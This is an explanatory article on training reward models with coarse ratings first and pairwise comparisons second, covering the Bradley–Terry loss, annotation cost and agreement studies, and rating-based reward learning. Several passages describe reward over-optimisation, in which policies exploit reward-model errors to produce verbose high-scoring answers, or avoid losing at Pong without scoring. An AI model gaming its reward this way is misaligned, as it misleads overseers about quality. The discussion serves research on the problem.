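# Learning a reward model in two phases: coarse ratings first, pairwise comparisons second

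## What is a two-phase reward learning schedule?

A two-phase reward learning schedule is a way to train a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour as people would. In the coarse phase, people give many examples of behaviour quick, coarse labels, such as a thumbs-up or a grade from 0 to 4. In the refinement phase, they compare two examples that the model scores nearly alike and choose the better one. Developers then use the reward model to train a policy, the system whose behaviour they ultimately care about.

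*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives the clearest argument for that order. It studies how to pick the best few candidates, such as job applicants or language models, from a large pool with a limited number of human judgments. A handful of ratings shows roughly how good a candidate is, but ratings are poor at separating close rivals. Comparisons do this well, but at the start nobody knows which candidates are close rivals, and a comparison may be wasted on what turn out to be the two worst in the pool. So ratings should dominate early and comparisons late. Goldberger and Rudi don't train a reward model, which would also have to score behaviour that nobody has judged.

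### Why reward models exist

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. This works well when someone can write down a formula for the reward, as with the score of a video game, but nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a helpful answer. A person could score every attempt instead, but the system may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for anyone to watch.

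Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge a small sample of behaviour, fitted a neural network to the judgments, and used it to score the rest. Others had learned rewards from human judgments before, mostly on simpler problems and often with hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. Their system ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acted in its environment, and a standard algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, the system picked pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the clip with the better behaviour. The third refitted the reward model to all the choices made so far. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained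 with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task with no reward function.

Developers of language models took over the recipe under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives part of its appeal: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the book's title, describe the usual construction. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. To train the policy, they sample responses, score them, and change the policy's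 weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity they maximise is

average score − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began, and τ sets the price of moving. A simpler use of the reward model leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

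### Why an accurate reward model can still train a poor policy

The KL penalty is used because reward models make mistakes. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training pushes the policy towards both kinds. Liu and colleagues explain that this can happen even when the reward model's average error is small, because training concentrates the policy's output where the model overrates responses, and some of that output will be unlike anything in the labelled data. The policy then typically produces repetitive or long-winded answers that score well but that people dislike.

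When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys went on indefinitely. They concluded that people have to keep judging while the policy learns. Any schedule that gathers both ratings and comparisons before training the policy runs the same risk.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those comparisons and optimised policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. With more comparisons, gold scores were higher and fell less, although below about 2,000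 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Returns diminish quickly, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent, and only if K is large enough. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human. The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about how good the responses are. A two-phase schedule deliberately violates that assumption, so this limit on the gain may not apply to it.

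The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of pairs kept out of training that it ranks in the same order as people do. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related test, in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Among 17 reward models used to train policies, the weakest gave worse policies, but all the decent ones gave about equally good policies, and some top scorers helped little because they came from a different base model than the policy did.

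One reason, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also needs some distance between them. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the ones the policy is likely to produce, the training signal is very weak. The paper proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that such a perfectly accurate model can improve the policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. So showing that a round of comparisons raised pairwise accuracy does not show that the policy got better.

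### Items, labels and the value behind them

An item is whatever people judge, either a language model's response to a prompt or a trajectory, which is a stretch of an agent's behaviour, such as a robot's attempt to open a drawer. A coarse label places one item on a scale with few levels and takes little effort to give. It is called a rating when a person gives it to one item at a time. Lambert describes two common forms of rating, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a chatbot's reply and the scale from 1 to 5. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better. Lambert notes that a model can learn from this choice even when both answers are wrong.

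Training one model on both ratings and comparisons makes sense only if they measure the same thing. The standard assumption is that each item has a latent utility, a true value that nobody observes, and that ratings and comparisons are both noisy measurements of it. This assumption is convenient but may be somewhat false. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that comparisons derived by subtracting one rating from another were lacklustre training data. They suspect that people have different expectations of an answer when they grade it alone.

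The label budget is the total money or time available for human judgments. Planning a schedule is useful mainly because this budget is limited. In the simulations in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), ratings alone, comparisons alone and a mixture of the two all recovered the true scores once the budget was large enough. Real budgets run out before that point. Lambert gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract for human preference data.

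Here, a label is global if it places an item on a scale that all items share, and local if it settles only the order of two similar items. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in a study of Chinese paintings, which the same experts graded from 1 to 5 and also compared in pairs. The comparisons gave more consistent rankings, but a ranking has no units, so the ratings were needed to put landscapes and figure paintings on one scale. A comparison between a masterpiece and a scribble would not be local, and a refinement phase leaves out such pairs because the ratings already determine their order.

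### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on comparisons, a developer needs a rule that turns two scores into a predicted choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two items, and the logistic function σ converts any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to the person's actual choice:

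loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that people will choose A 69 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.37 if the person chooses A and 1.17 if the person chooses B. After a choice of B, training lowers A's score and raises B's, and this adjustment is more than twice as strong as the one after the expected choice of A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

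The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss, so comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. With language models, people normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the zero point can also differ from prompt to prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt, and nothing to the responses to another, wouldn't change the loss. These comparisons therefore give no direct evidence about whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to a different one, but ratings do, at least roughly.

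### One small schedule from start to finish

A hypothetical developer has 250 prompts with four responses each, 1,000 responses in all, and a labeling budget of 1,400 units. Each rating uses one unit and each comparison uses two.

In the coarse phase, people grade every response from 0 to 4, which uses 1,000 units. The developer trains a language model that outputs a single number to predict these grades, by minimizing the squared difference between prediction and grade. Two responses to the same prompt, A and B, both received a 3, and the model scores them 3.1 and 3.0. Both are safely above the responses with scores near 1, but the 0.1 gap between A and B is too small to trust.

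Four responses per prompt make six possible pairs, or 1,500 pairs across all prompts. Comparing all of them would take 3,000 units. The developer instead computes the gap in score for each pair and sends people the 200 pairs with the smallest gaps, which uses the remaining 400 units. This is a simple form of active query, in which the developer uses the current model to pick questions whose answers are likely to be informative. The pair of A and B is among the 200, and the person picks B.

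In the refinement phase, the developer resumes training from the weights learned on the grades (a warm start) and reduces the Bradley–Terry loss on the 200 comparisons. The model had given A a 52 per cent chance of winning, so the choice of B produces a loss of 0.74. Training lowers A's score and raises B's, perhaps to 2.9 and 3.2, which are still far above the scores of the poor responses. The same network produces every score, so the update also shifts the scores of other responses that resemble A or B, including many that nobody has compared. The 200 comparisons can therefore improve the scores of 1,000 items, but a careless batch can also make the scores of many responses outside it less accurate.

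### Neighbouring methods, and the lack of a name

A two-phase schedule takes place entirely within the fitting of the reward model, which learns from ratings first and comparisons second. It differs from the approach of *The Benefits of Diversity*, which combines ratings and comparisons in a single estimate. It also differs from the usual sequence for language models, in which developers first train the policy to imitate answers that people have written (supervised fine-tuning), then fit a reward model to comparisons, and then optimise the policy. The first stage of that sequence trains the policy and produces no scores.

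The idea has no agreed name. Goldberger and Rudi write of combining ratings and comparisons adaptively, Zhao and colleagues of fusing them with ratings as anchors, and Wang and colleagues of initialising a Bradley–Terry model from a regression model. These works also study somewhat different things. Wang and colleagues train a reward model on human ratings and then on human comparisons, but their annotators gave both in one sitting, and the ratings weren't used to choose which pairs to compare. Goldberger and Rudi use early judgments to guide later ones, in simulation, for a selection problem. Some work in robotics starts from demonstrations instead of ratings, and some work with language models takes its coarse labels from web votes or from another model. Anyone who wants evidence on the full schedule has to combine results from cases like these and judge how much of each applies.

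## What do ratings and comparisons each tell, and what do they cost?

### One utility behind both labels

A developer who divides a budget between ratings and comparisons needs to know how much each label reveals about an item's latent utility. Goldberger and Rudi give a formula for each. A person gives item i a thumbs-up, or prefers item i to item j, with these probabilities:

P(thumbs-up for i) = Φ(β0(θi − θ0))

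P(i over j) = Φ(β1(θi − θj))

Here θi and θj are the utilities of the two items, and the threshold θ0 is the utility at which a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are equally likely. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. It serves the same purpose as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, and *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk et al., 2019) reports that the two lead to similar scores in practice. The precisions β0 and β1 measure how reliably people rate and compare, respectively. At a precision of zero, both possible labels are equally likely, whatever the utilities.

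The two formulas look alike because the model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose utility is the threshold θ0. *The Benefits of Diversity* builds on the same idea and estimates the threshold from the data. Because of the threshold, ratings also provide information about the general level of the items, which comparisons can't provide because they depend only on differences. The general level is irrelevant for picking the best few candidates, and Goldberger and Rudi had to correct an early version of their algorithm that favoured ratings merely because they reduce uncertainty about that level.

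The formulas leave the units of utility open, since doubling all the utilities and the threshold while halving both precisions changes no probability. Goldberger and Rudi fix the units by giving the utilities a variance of 10, so that a typical item lies about 3 units from the average. They then assume that a rating puts a random item on the correct side of the threshold 75 per cent of the time and that a comparison orders two random items correctly 85 per cent of the time. With the threshold at the average, 0, their calibration formulas simplify to

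rating accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(β0√10)/π

comparison accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(β1√20)/π

which give β0 = 0.316 and β1 = 0.439. (The 20 is there because the difference between two independent utilities has twice the variance of one.) The two accuracies are assumptions for a simulation, and nobody measured them.

### Two close items and two distant ones

Two good items with utilities 3 and 4 get a thumbs-up with probability 0.83 and 0.90 respectively, so usually both get one and the ratings tie. The ratings show the correct order only when the better item gets a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down, which happens about 15 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.17). The table adds a second pair, in which the worse item has a utility of −3 and gets a thumbs-up only 17 per cent of the time.

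| | Utilities 3 and 4 | Utilities −3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two ratings tie | 76% | 24% |
| Two ratings give the right order | 15% | 74% |
| Two ratings give the wrong order | 9% | 2% |
| One comparison gives the right order | 67% | 99.9% |

Two ratings, with ties settled by a coin toss, order the close pair correctly 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Under the model, it takes about ten ratings of each item, twenty in all, to match the accuracy of a single comparison. In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, a comparison costs as much as two or three ratings, so comparing this pair costs much less than rating it to the same accuracy.

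Even for the distant pair, a comparison is more likely to find the right order, at 99.9 per cent against 86 per cent for two ratings with a coin toss to break ties. But a comparison gives only the order of the two items, while ratings also place each item relative to the threshold, and so roughly relative to everything else in the pool. Rating twenty items once takes twenty judgments, while comparing every pair once would take 190. Ratings are useful in the coarse phase because they give this rough placement across the whole pool, and also because of their price, if they really are cheaper.

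A scale with more levels would break some of the ties. If people could report their exact impression of an item, with the same noise, two ratings would order the close pair correctly 59 per cent of the time. The remaining gap to 67 per cent comes from the assumption that people rate less precisely than they compare. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimated this difference from human judgments of image and video quality, dividing the spread of people's ratings of an item by the spread of the impressions behind their comparisons. The ratio was 1.24 for one collection of still images, 1.5 for compressed video, and 0.8 for another image collection, where ratings were more precise than comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi's numbers imply a ratio of about 2, which means they assume ratings are less precise relative to comparisons than in any of these collections.

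With a ratio of 1.24, two exact ratings would be right 64 per cent of the time, close to what a comparison achieves. Two thumbs-up-or-down ratings would still be right only 52 per cent of the time, because more precise raters would give both of these good items a thumbs-up almost every time. But more levels don't help if people mostly use the top ones. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), crowdworkers gave about 80 per cent of a language model's answers more than 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a large share got a 7.

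### Are ratings really cheaper?

Timed studies of people offer mixed support for the premise. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six Microsoft employees judged web pages for 51 search queries. The median time was 6.33 seconds to grade a page on a five-level scale from "Bad" to "Perfect", and 2.87 seconds to choose between two pages. Choosing was faster partly because the interface kept the preferred page on the screen and replaced only the other one, so the assessor usually had a single new page to read. When a page appeared for the first time, the median for a choice was 3.89 seconds, still well below the time for a grade, but the page beside it was usually familiar.

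Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found a similar difference with still images, where a rating took 7.7 seconds and a comparison took 3.4 seconds. Their scale ran from 0 to 100, much finer than a coarse label, and people spent about half of the 7.7 seconds choosing a number. In the video experiment, everyone watched for a fixed ten seconds before answering, then took 6.1 seconds to decide on a rating or 1.2 seconds to decide on a comparison.

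The result changes when the items take longer to view. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people clips of a talking avatar and asked how human-like its gestures were. Each person rated some clips from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. A comparison page took 25 seconds on average. A rating page took 31 seconds but held two clips, so a single rating took 15 or 16 seconds, and one comparison took as long as 1.6 ratings. The study concludes that comparisons are slightly faster, but it bases this on the time per page. Comparisons may be slower still for text, because people could play both clips at once but can't read two pages at once.

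A rough formula reconciles these results. A rating takes the time needed to view one item and choose a level. A comparison takes the time needed to view whichever of the two items are new to the person and choose one. If both are new, the comparison is faster only when viewing the extra item takes less time than the quicker decision saves. That saving was 4.9 seconds in the video experiment, so ratings would be faster for items that take more than about five seconds to view. The threshold would be lower for a thumbs-up, which presumably takes less thought than a score on a fine scale.

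Most answers from a language model take far longer than five seconds to read, so comparing two unread answers should take nearly twice as long as rating one. The lower of Goldberger and Rudi's two prices is then about right. An older set of human judgments, reanalysed by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, also suggests that comparisons take longer when the items are slow to read. People judging the number of spelling mistakes in texts spent 17,505 seconds in all on comparisons and 9,706 on ratings. For judging ages from photographs of faces, the totals were 2,790 seconds for comparisons and 6,462 for ratings. These totals are only suggestive, because they also depend on how many judgments of each kind the experimenters collected. For clips of one or two seconds, like those that Christiano and colleagues used to teach simulated robots, a comparison may well take less time than a rating, and the only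 reason for a coarse phase would then be the information that ratings give about level.

When a model writes the labels, researchers pay for computing instead of annotators' reading time. Bansal and colleagues paid GPT-3.5 $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, so each comparison cost 2.1 times as much as a rating. They had to ask for each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, because language models tend to favour one position.

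Ranking a whole list can also take longer by comparisons than by grades, even when each comparison is quicker. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that scoring N texts takes a number of judgments proportional to N. Sorting them by comparisons takes a number proportional to N log N if the choices are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and to N² if they aren't. Carterette's assessors were transitive in over 99 per cent of cases, and they could mark a page as "Bad" to remove it from all later comparisons. Transitivity and the "Bad" button together reduced the comparisons needed to order 15 pages from 105 to about 40. At the median times, 40 comparisons take 115 seconds and 15 grades take 95, although each comparison took less than half as long as a grade. The "Bad" button was itself a coarse label, and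 pressing it once placed a page below every acceptable page.

### How far people agree with one another

Comparisons cost more than ratings, but assessors usually agree more often when making them. Two of Carterette's assessors, shown the same two pages, chose the same one about 76 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead derived the choices from grades and broke ties at random, agreement fell to about 66 per cent. Ties account for much of that gap. If two assessors would have agreed on more than 80 per cent of the tied pairs, grades would have produced higher agreement than comparisons.

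Assessors often disagreed about grades in the middle of the scale. When one called a page "Good", another agreed 29 per cent of the time and called it "Fair" 35 per cent of the time. They agreed more at the ends of the scale, with 58 per cent agreement on "Bad". This pattern is reasonable for a coarse phase, which mainly has to separate the bad from the good.

In the gesture study, the average judgment of twelve people had a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect. For a single person, agreement beyond chance was poor with either label, at 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings. Participants had no clear preference between the two methods, as the 56 per cent who preferred comparing was statistically indistinguishable from half.

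### When a thumbs-up changes its meaning

People differ in how good an item must be to deserve a thumbs-up, which affects ratings but not comparisons. The model represents this difference as different thresholds. Suppose a lenient rater has a threshold of −1.58 and a strict one a threshold of 1.58, values that Goldberger and Rudi use in a stress test. The lenient rater gives an item with utility 3 a thumbs-up 93 per cent of the time, while the strict rater gives a better item, with utility 4, a thumbs-up only 78 per cent of the time. If the lenient rater rates the worse item and the strict rater rates the better one, their ratings are about three and a half times as likely to show the wrong order as the right one. In a comparison the threshold cancels out, so strict and lenient people give the same answers.

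Thresholds also change with the circumstances. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that an image rated 4 out of 5 in one experiment could get a 2 in another, depending on how the experimenters trained the participants and which other images they showed. Similarly, if researchers collect ratings over several months while the policy improves, raters may get used to better answers and give a 3 to an answer they would once have given a 4.

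Mixing human and model raters has a similar effect. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to grade search results on the same scale as human assessors. Over three years of test data, the tool gave the top grade to 3,063 documents, while people gave it to 2,429. The tool judged 14,961 documents irrelevant, compared with 17,376 for people. Yet ranking search engines by either set of grades produced very similar results, with correlations of 0.87 or more. A shift in strictness does little harm if one rater grades everything, but pooling grades from different raters as if they shared a threshold is risky.

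Detailed guidelines and training reduce the problem. Estimating a threshold for each rater also reduces it, if each rates enough items. Goldberger and Rudi do neither and treat the variation as extra noise, which was tolerable in simulation. When they gave their algorithm wrong assumptions about people's thresholds or accuracy, the shortfall in the quality of the chosen items grew by at most 27 per cent in 16 of 18 settings.

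### Whether ratings and comparisons agree

The shared-utility model fails more seriously if people use different standards when they rate and when they compare. To test this, Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model, and had 13 crowdworkers rate the answers one at a time while 13 others compared them. They combined three people's labels for each judgment and counted a match when the ratings and the comparison favoured the same answer or both showed a tie. Only 40.6 per cent of the pairs matched, and the paper describes the mismatches as an inconsistency problem.

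Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons involved ties, which makes it less alarming. In 45 per cent of the pairs, one method showed a tie and the other a preference, as the shared-utility model predicts for close items and a scale with few levels. The two methods favoured opposite answers in only 14.2 per cent of the pairs. When both showed a preference, they agreed about two times out of three.

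People also disagree with one another when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. The same scoring gives about 63 per cent agreement between ratings and comparisons. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because combined labels from three people should be steadier than one person's, so people may still apply somewhat different standards when they rate and when they compare. But most of the reported inconsistency looks like noise on close pairs. The paper's analysis supports this, since the pairs on which ratings and comparisons agreed had larger gaps in rating.

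The paper's evidence that raters and comparers apply different standards comes mostly from a few examples with explanations. In one, comparers liked an answer for being dense, while raters marked it down for the same reason. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

In the gesture study, the same people used both methods, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.45, meaning they agreed on roughly 72 per cent of pairs. Even if people had applied one standard throughout, the rankings could not have agreed perfectly, because a clip's comparison score depended on which clip it was compared with. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues averaged many judgments and put the comparisons on a common scale, the correlation with ratings was 0.97 for video and about 0.92 for still images. This strongly supports a shared utility behind ratings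 and comparisons, though image quality is simpler than the quality of an answer. Wang and colleagues had less success turning ratings of language model responses into comparisons, as mentioned earlier.

Recent studies of language models as judges show that both ratings and comparisons can mislead when two responses are close. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model that scored two responses to the same prompt separately gave them equal scores 67 per cent of the time. Comparing them directly almost always produced a winner and substantially improved the choice on 7,000 pairs, so the model could detect differences that its scores didn't show. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two smaller models gave nearly equal average scores to two sets of responses but still picked winners when forced to choose, and the winners often changed when researchers repeated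 the question. A forced comparison can reveal a slight preference or create one, and a single answer doesn't show which. Allowing ties or asking more than once would help distinguish the two.

*TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases where a model prefers the response it had scored lower, and others where its preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistencies are concentrated in close pairs, which matter least for recovering the overall ranking. If so, they are a bigger problem for a refinement phase, which compares only close pairs, than for ranking the whole pool.

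For the shared-utility model, the important distinction is between noise and bias. Noise makes ratings and comparisons disagree on individual pairs, but it averages out as labels accumulate. Bias does not. Suppose that people who compare give item i a bonus of δi for some trait that raters ignore. The chance of preferring i to j becomes

P(i over j) = Φ(β1(θi − θj + δi − δj))

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that both people and models are more prone to reward superficial traits such as length and tone when they compare responses than when they score them separately. If the worse item in each earlier pair gets a bonus of 1.5 for its length, the better item still wins 99 per cent of the time in the distant pair, but only 41 per cent of the time in the close pair. Further comparisons of the close pair then make the reward model more confident in the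 wrong order. A refinement phase would therefore train the model to score longer responses higher among the best ones, where ratings are too coarse to correct the error.

A developer can check for this with a pilot before committing the budget. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend having people both rate and compare a subset of the items to find out which label is noisier for the task. If several people judge each item and each pair, the pilot can also expose bias, because averaging the judgments should reduce disagreements due to noise but not those due to different standards.

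## How does a reward model learn from coarse labels?

The coarse phase starts with a set of graded items and a network that outputs one number per item. The right loss for training the network on these grades depends on whether the developer treats a grade as a number to predict, a category, a place in an order, or a way to form pairs for comparison. Researchers have tried all four with ratings from people or simulated raters. The same losses would work for web votes, or for low grades that a program gives to poor trajectories.

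### Predicting the grade itself

The simplest loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(x) − g)²

Here g is the grade of item x and r(x) is the model's score for it. If people grade a certain kind of answer 3 two-thirds of the time and 4 the rest, the score with the lowest average loss is the mean, 3.33. So a model can learn scores that lie between the grades.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia trained reward models this way. Their data contain 21,362 responses with grades from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes, and the network outputs one number for each attribute. With a base model of 340 billion parameters, the reward model scored 92.0 per cent on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. This was the highest score at the time. At least three people graded each response, and the researchers and their contractor threw out about half of all the annotations.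 Agreement between graders on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.79 in the final data, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the score depended on careful grading, a model trained on quick thumbs-up ratings might do much worse.

*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) argues that predicting several attributes helps a model to distinguish helpfulness from length. The overall benefit isn't clear, though. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used a newer base model and got 93.0 per cent with helpfulness grades alone, compared with 92.4 per cent with all five attributes.

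A model trained to reduce squared error on single items also learns about their order. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing this error also reduces an upper bound on the error in predicted comparisons. If each of two scores is within 0.2 of its true value, their difference is within 0.4 of the true difference. The logistic function changes by at most a quarter of the change in its input, so the predicted probability is off by at most 0.1. An error of 0.4 can't reverse the order of two items whose true scores are 3 apart, but it can easily do so if they are 0.1 apart. The proof also uses errors measured against the true score, while a grade is only a rounded version of that score. A model can therefore fit every grade perfectly and still put close items in the wrong order.

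Squared error also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Ordinal regression drops this assumption. It places a cut-point between each pair of neighbouring grades on the latent utility scale and estimates the cut-points from the data along with the rest of the model (*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, 2026). With two grades there is one cut-point, which is the threshold θ0 in Goldberger and Rudi's formula for a thumbs-up.

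### Predicting the class of a trajectory

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat ratings as classes, such as "bad", "fair" and "good". A person watches one short clip of a simulated robot and picks a class. The reward model scores every step of the clip, and the sum of these scores, with later steps counting slightly less, is the predicted return R. The method rescales the returns of all the rated clips so that they run from 0 to 1:

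R̃ = (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

It then sorts the clips by R̃ and sets boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the person put in it. If the person rated five clips bad, three fair and two good, the first boundary lies halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest returns, and the second lies halfway between the eighth and ninth. The number of clips in each class now matches the person's ratings, but the model may still have put the wrong clips in a class, and training has to correct that.

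The boundaries b determine how probable each class is:

P(class i) ∝ exp(−k(R̃ − bᵢ)(R̃ − bᵢ₊₁))

The product of the two brackets is negative only when the return lies between the boundaries of class i, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant k represents how reliable the rater is. With k = 30 and boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8, a clip with a return of 0.9 has an 82 per cent chance of being rated "good", an 18 per cent chance of being rated "fair", and about one chance in 80,000 of being rated "bad". The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In this example, the loss is 0.2 if the person chose "good", 1.7 if they chose "fair" and 11.3 if they chose "bad".

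A middle class is most probable when the return lies roughly in the middle of its range. White and colleagues write that this holds for every class, but the probability of the lowest class keeps rising as the return falls to 0, and that of the highest class keeps rising as the return approaches 1. With two classes and a boundary b, the formula for the upper class simplifies to σ(k(R̃ − b)), which is again a thumbs-up with a threshold.

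Because the returns are rescaled, adding the same amount to every return, or doubling them all, doesn't change the loss, so the learned reward has no fixed zero or unit. The model can still be used to distinguish good clips from bad ones, but only by comparing their returns with the boundaries.

### How many classes, and how much effort?

White and colleagues compared their method with learning from pairwise comparisons, first using simulated ratings and comparisons based on the true reward. On a walking task, more rating classes gave better results, and five or six classes beat comparisons. On a task with a four-legged robot, two or three classes beat comparisons, but more classes made the results worse. The researchers suspect this happened because they spaced the thresholds between the simulated rating classes evenly. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot by hand,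 three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, though there were only three runs for each number of classes.

Of the 20 participants in their user study, seven taught a simulated robot to run, seven taught one to swim and six taught one to do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and there were only two rating classes. Participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, which is about 4.3 seconds for a rating and 6.9 for a comparison. So, unlike the fine-scale ratings in the image and video studies, a choice between two classes can be quicker than a comparison even when the clips are very short. The difference was largest for running, where comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings, mainly because many of the pairs looked alike. Comparisons in a refinement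 phase may take longer than average for the same reason.

In the questionnaire, participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. They still liked the two methods equally.

For the same amount of human time, policies trained on ratings were about as good as those trained on comparisons, or better, though the evidence that they were better is weak. On the running task the averages were similar, partly because one participant's ratings produced a very poor policy. The paper then shows a consistent advantage for ratings among the three most successful participants in each task, but that comparison is unreliable because it selects people by their results.

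### Learning from ranks

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this cross-entropy loss pulls all the trajectories in a class towards the same return. The true reward function generally won't minimise the loss if it gives those trajectories different returns, even when every rating is correct. The objection holds despite the exception for the end classes, because the loss pulls their trajectories together too, towards 0 or 1.

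Their method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. At each step it draws one trajectory from every class, predicts their returns and ranks the trajectories from lowest return to highest, starting at 0. The loss is the mean squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its class number. Suppose a bad trajectory (class 0), a fair one (class 1) and a good one (class 2) receive ranks 1, 0 and 2. The loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, and training lowers the predicted return of the bad trajectory and raises that of the fair one.

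R4 uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns, because a small change in a return usually leaves its ordinary rank unchanged and so provides no gradient for training. In the paper's example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2 and soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that put all the rated trajectories from different classes in the right order, which include the true reward function. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the true reward function and that the soft ranks are accurate. A second version holds for rank errors of up to about 0.45 with three classes. The soft ranks in the example have larger errors, so the guarantee requires less smoothing.

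The guarantee also implies that two reward functions both minimise the loss even if they order the trajectories within a class in opposite ways, as long as they agree about the order between classes. No loss could determine the order within a class from the same ratings without an extra assumption.

Real ratings contain errors. Kharyal and colleagues show that the expected loss is lowest when a trajectory's soft rank equals its average rating. Random mistakes therefore do little harm if better trajectories still get higher ratings on average. Kharyal and colleagues also simulated errors by moving some trajectories into a neighbouring class. R4 did about as well with 80 per cent of the ratings altered as White's method did with 10 per cent altered.

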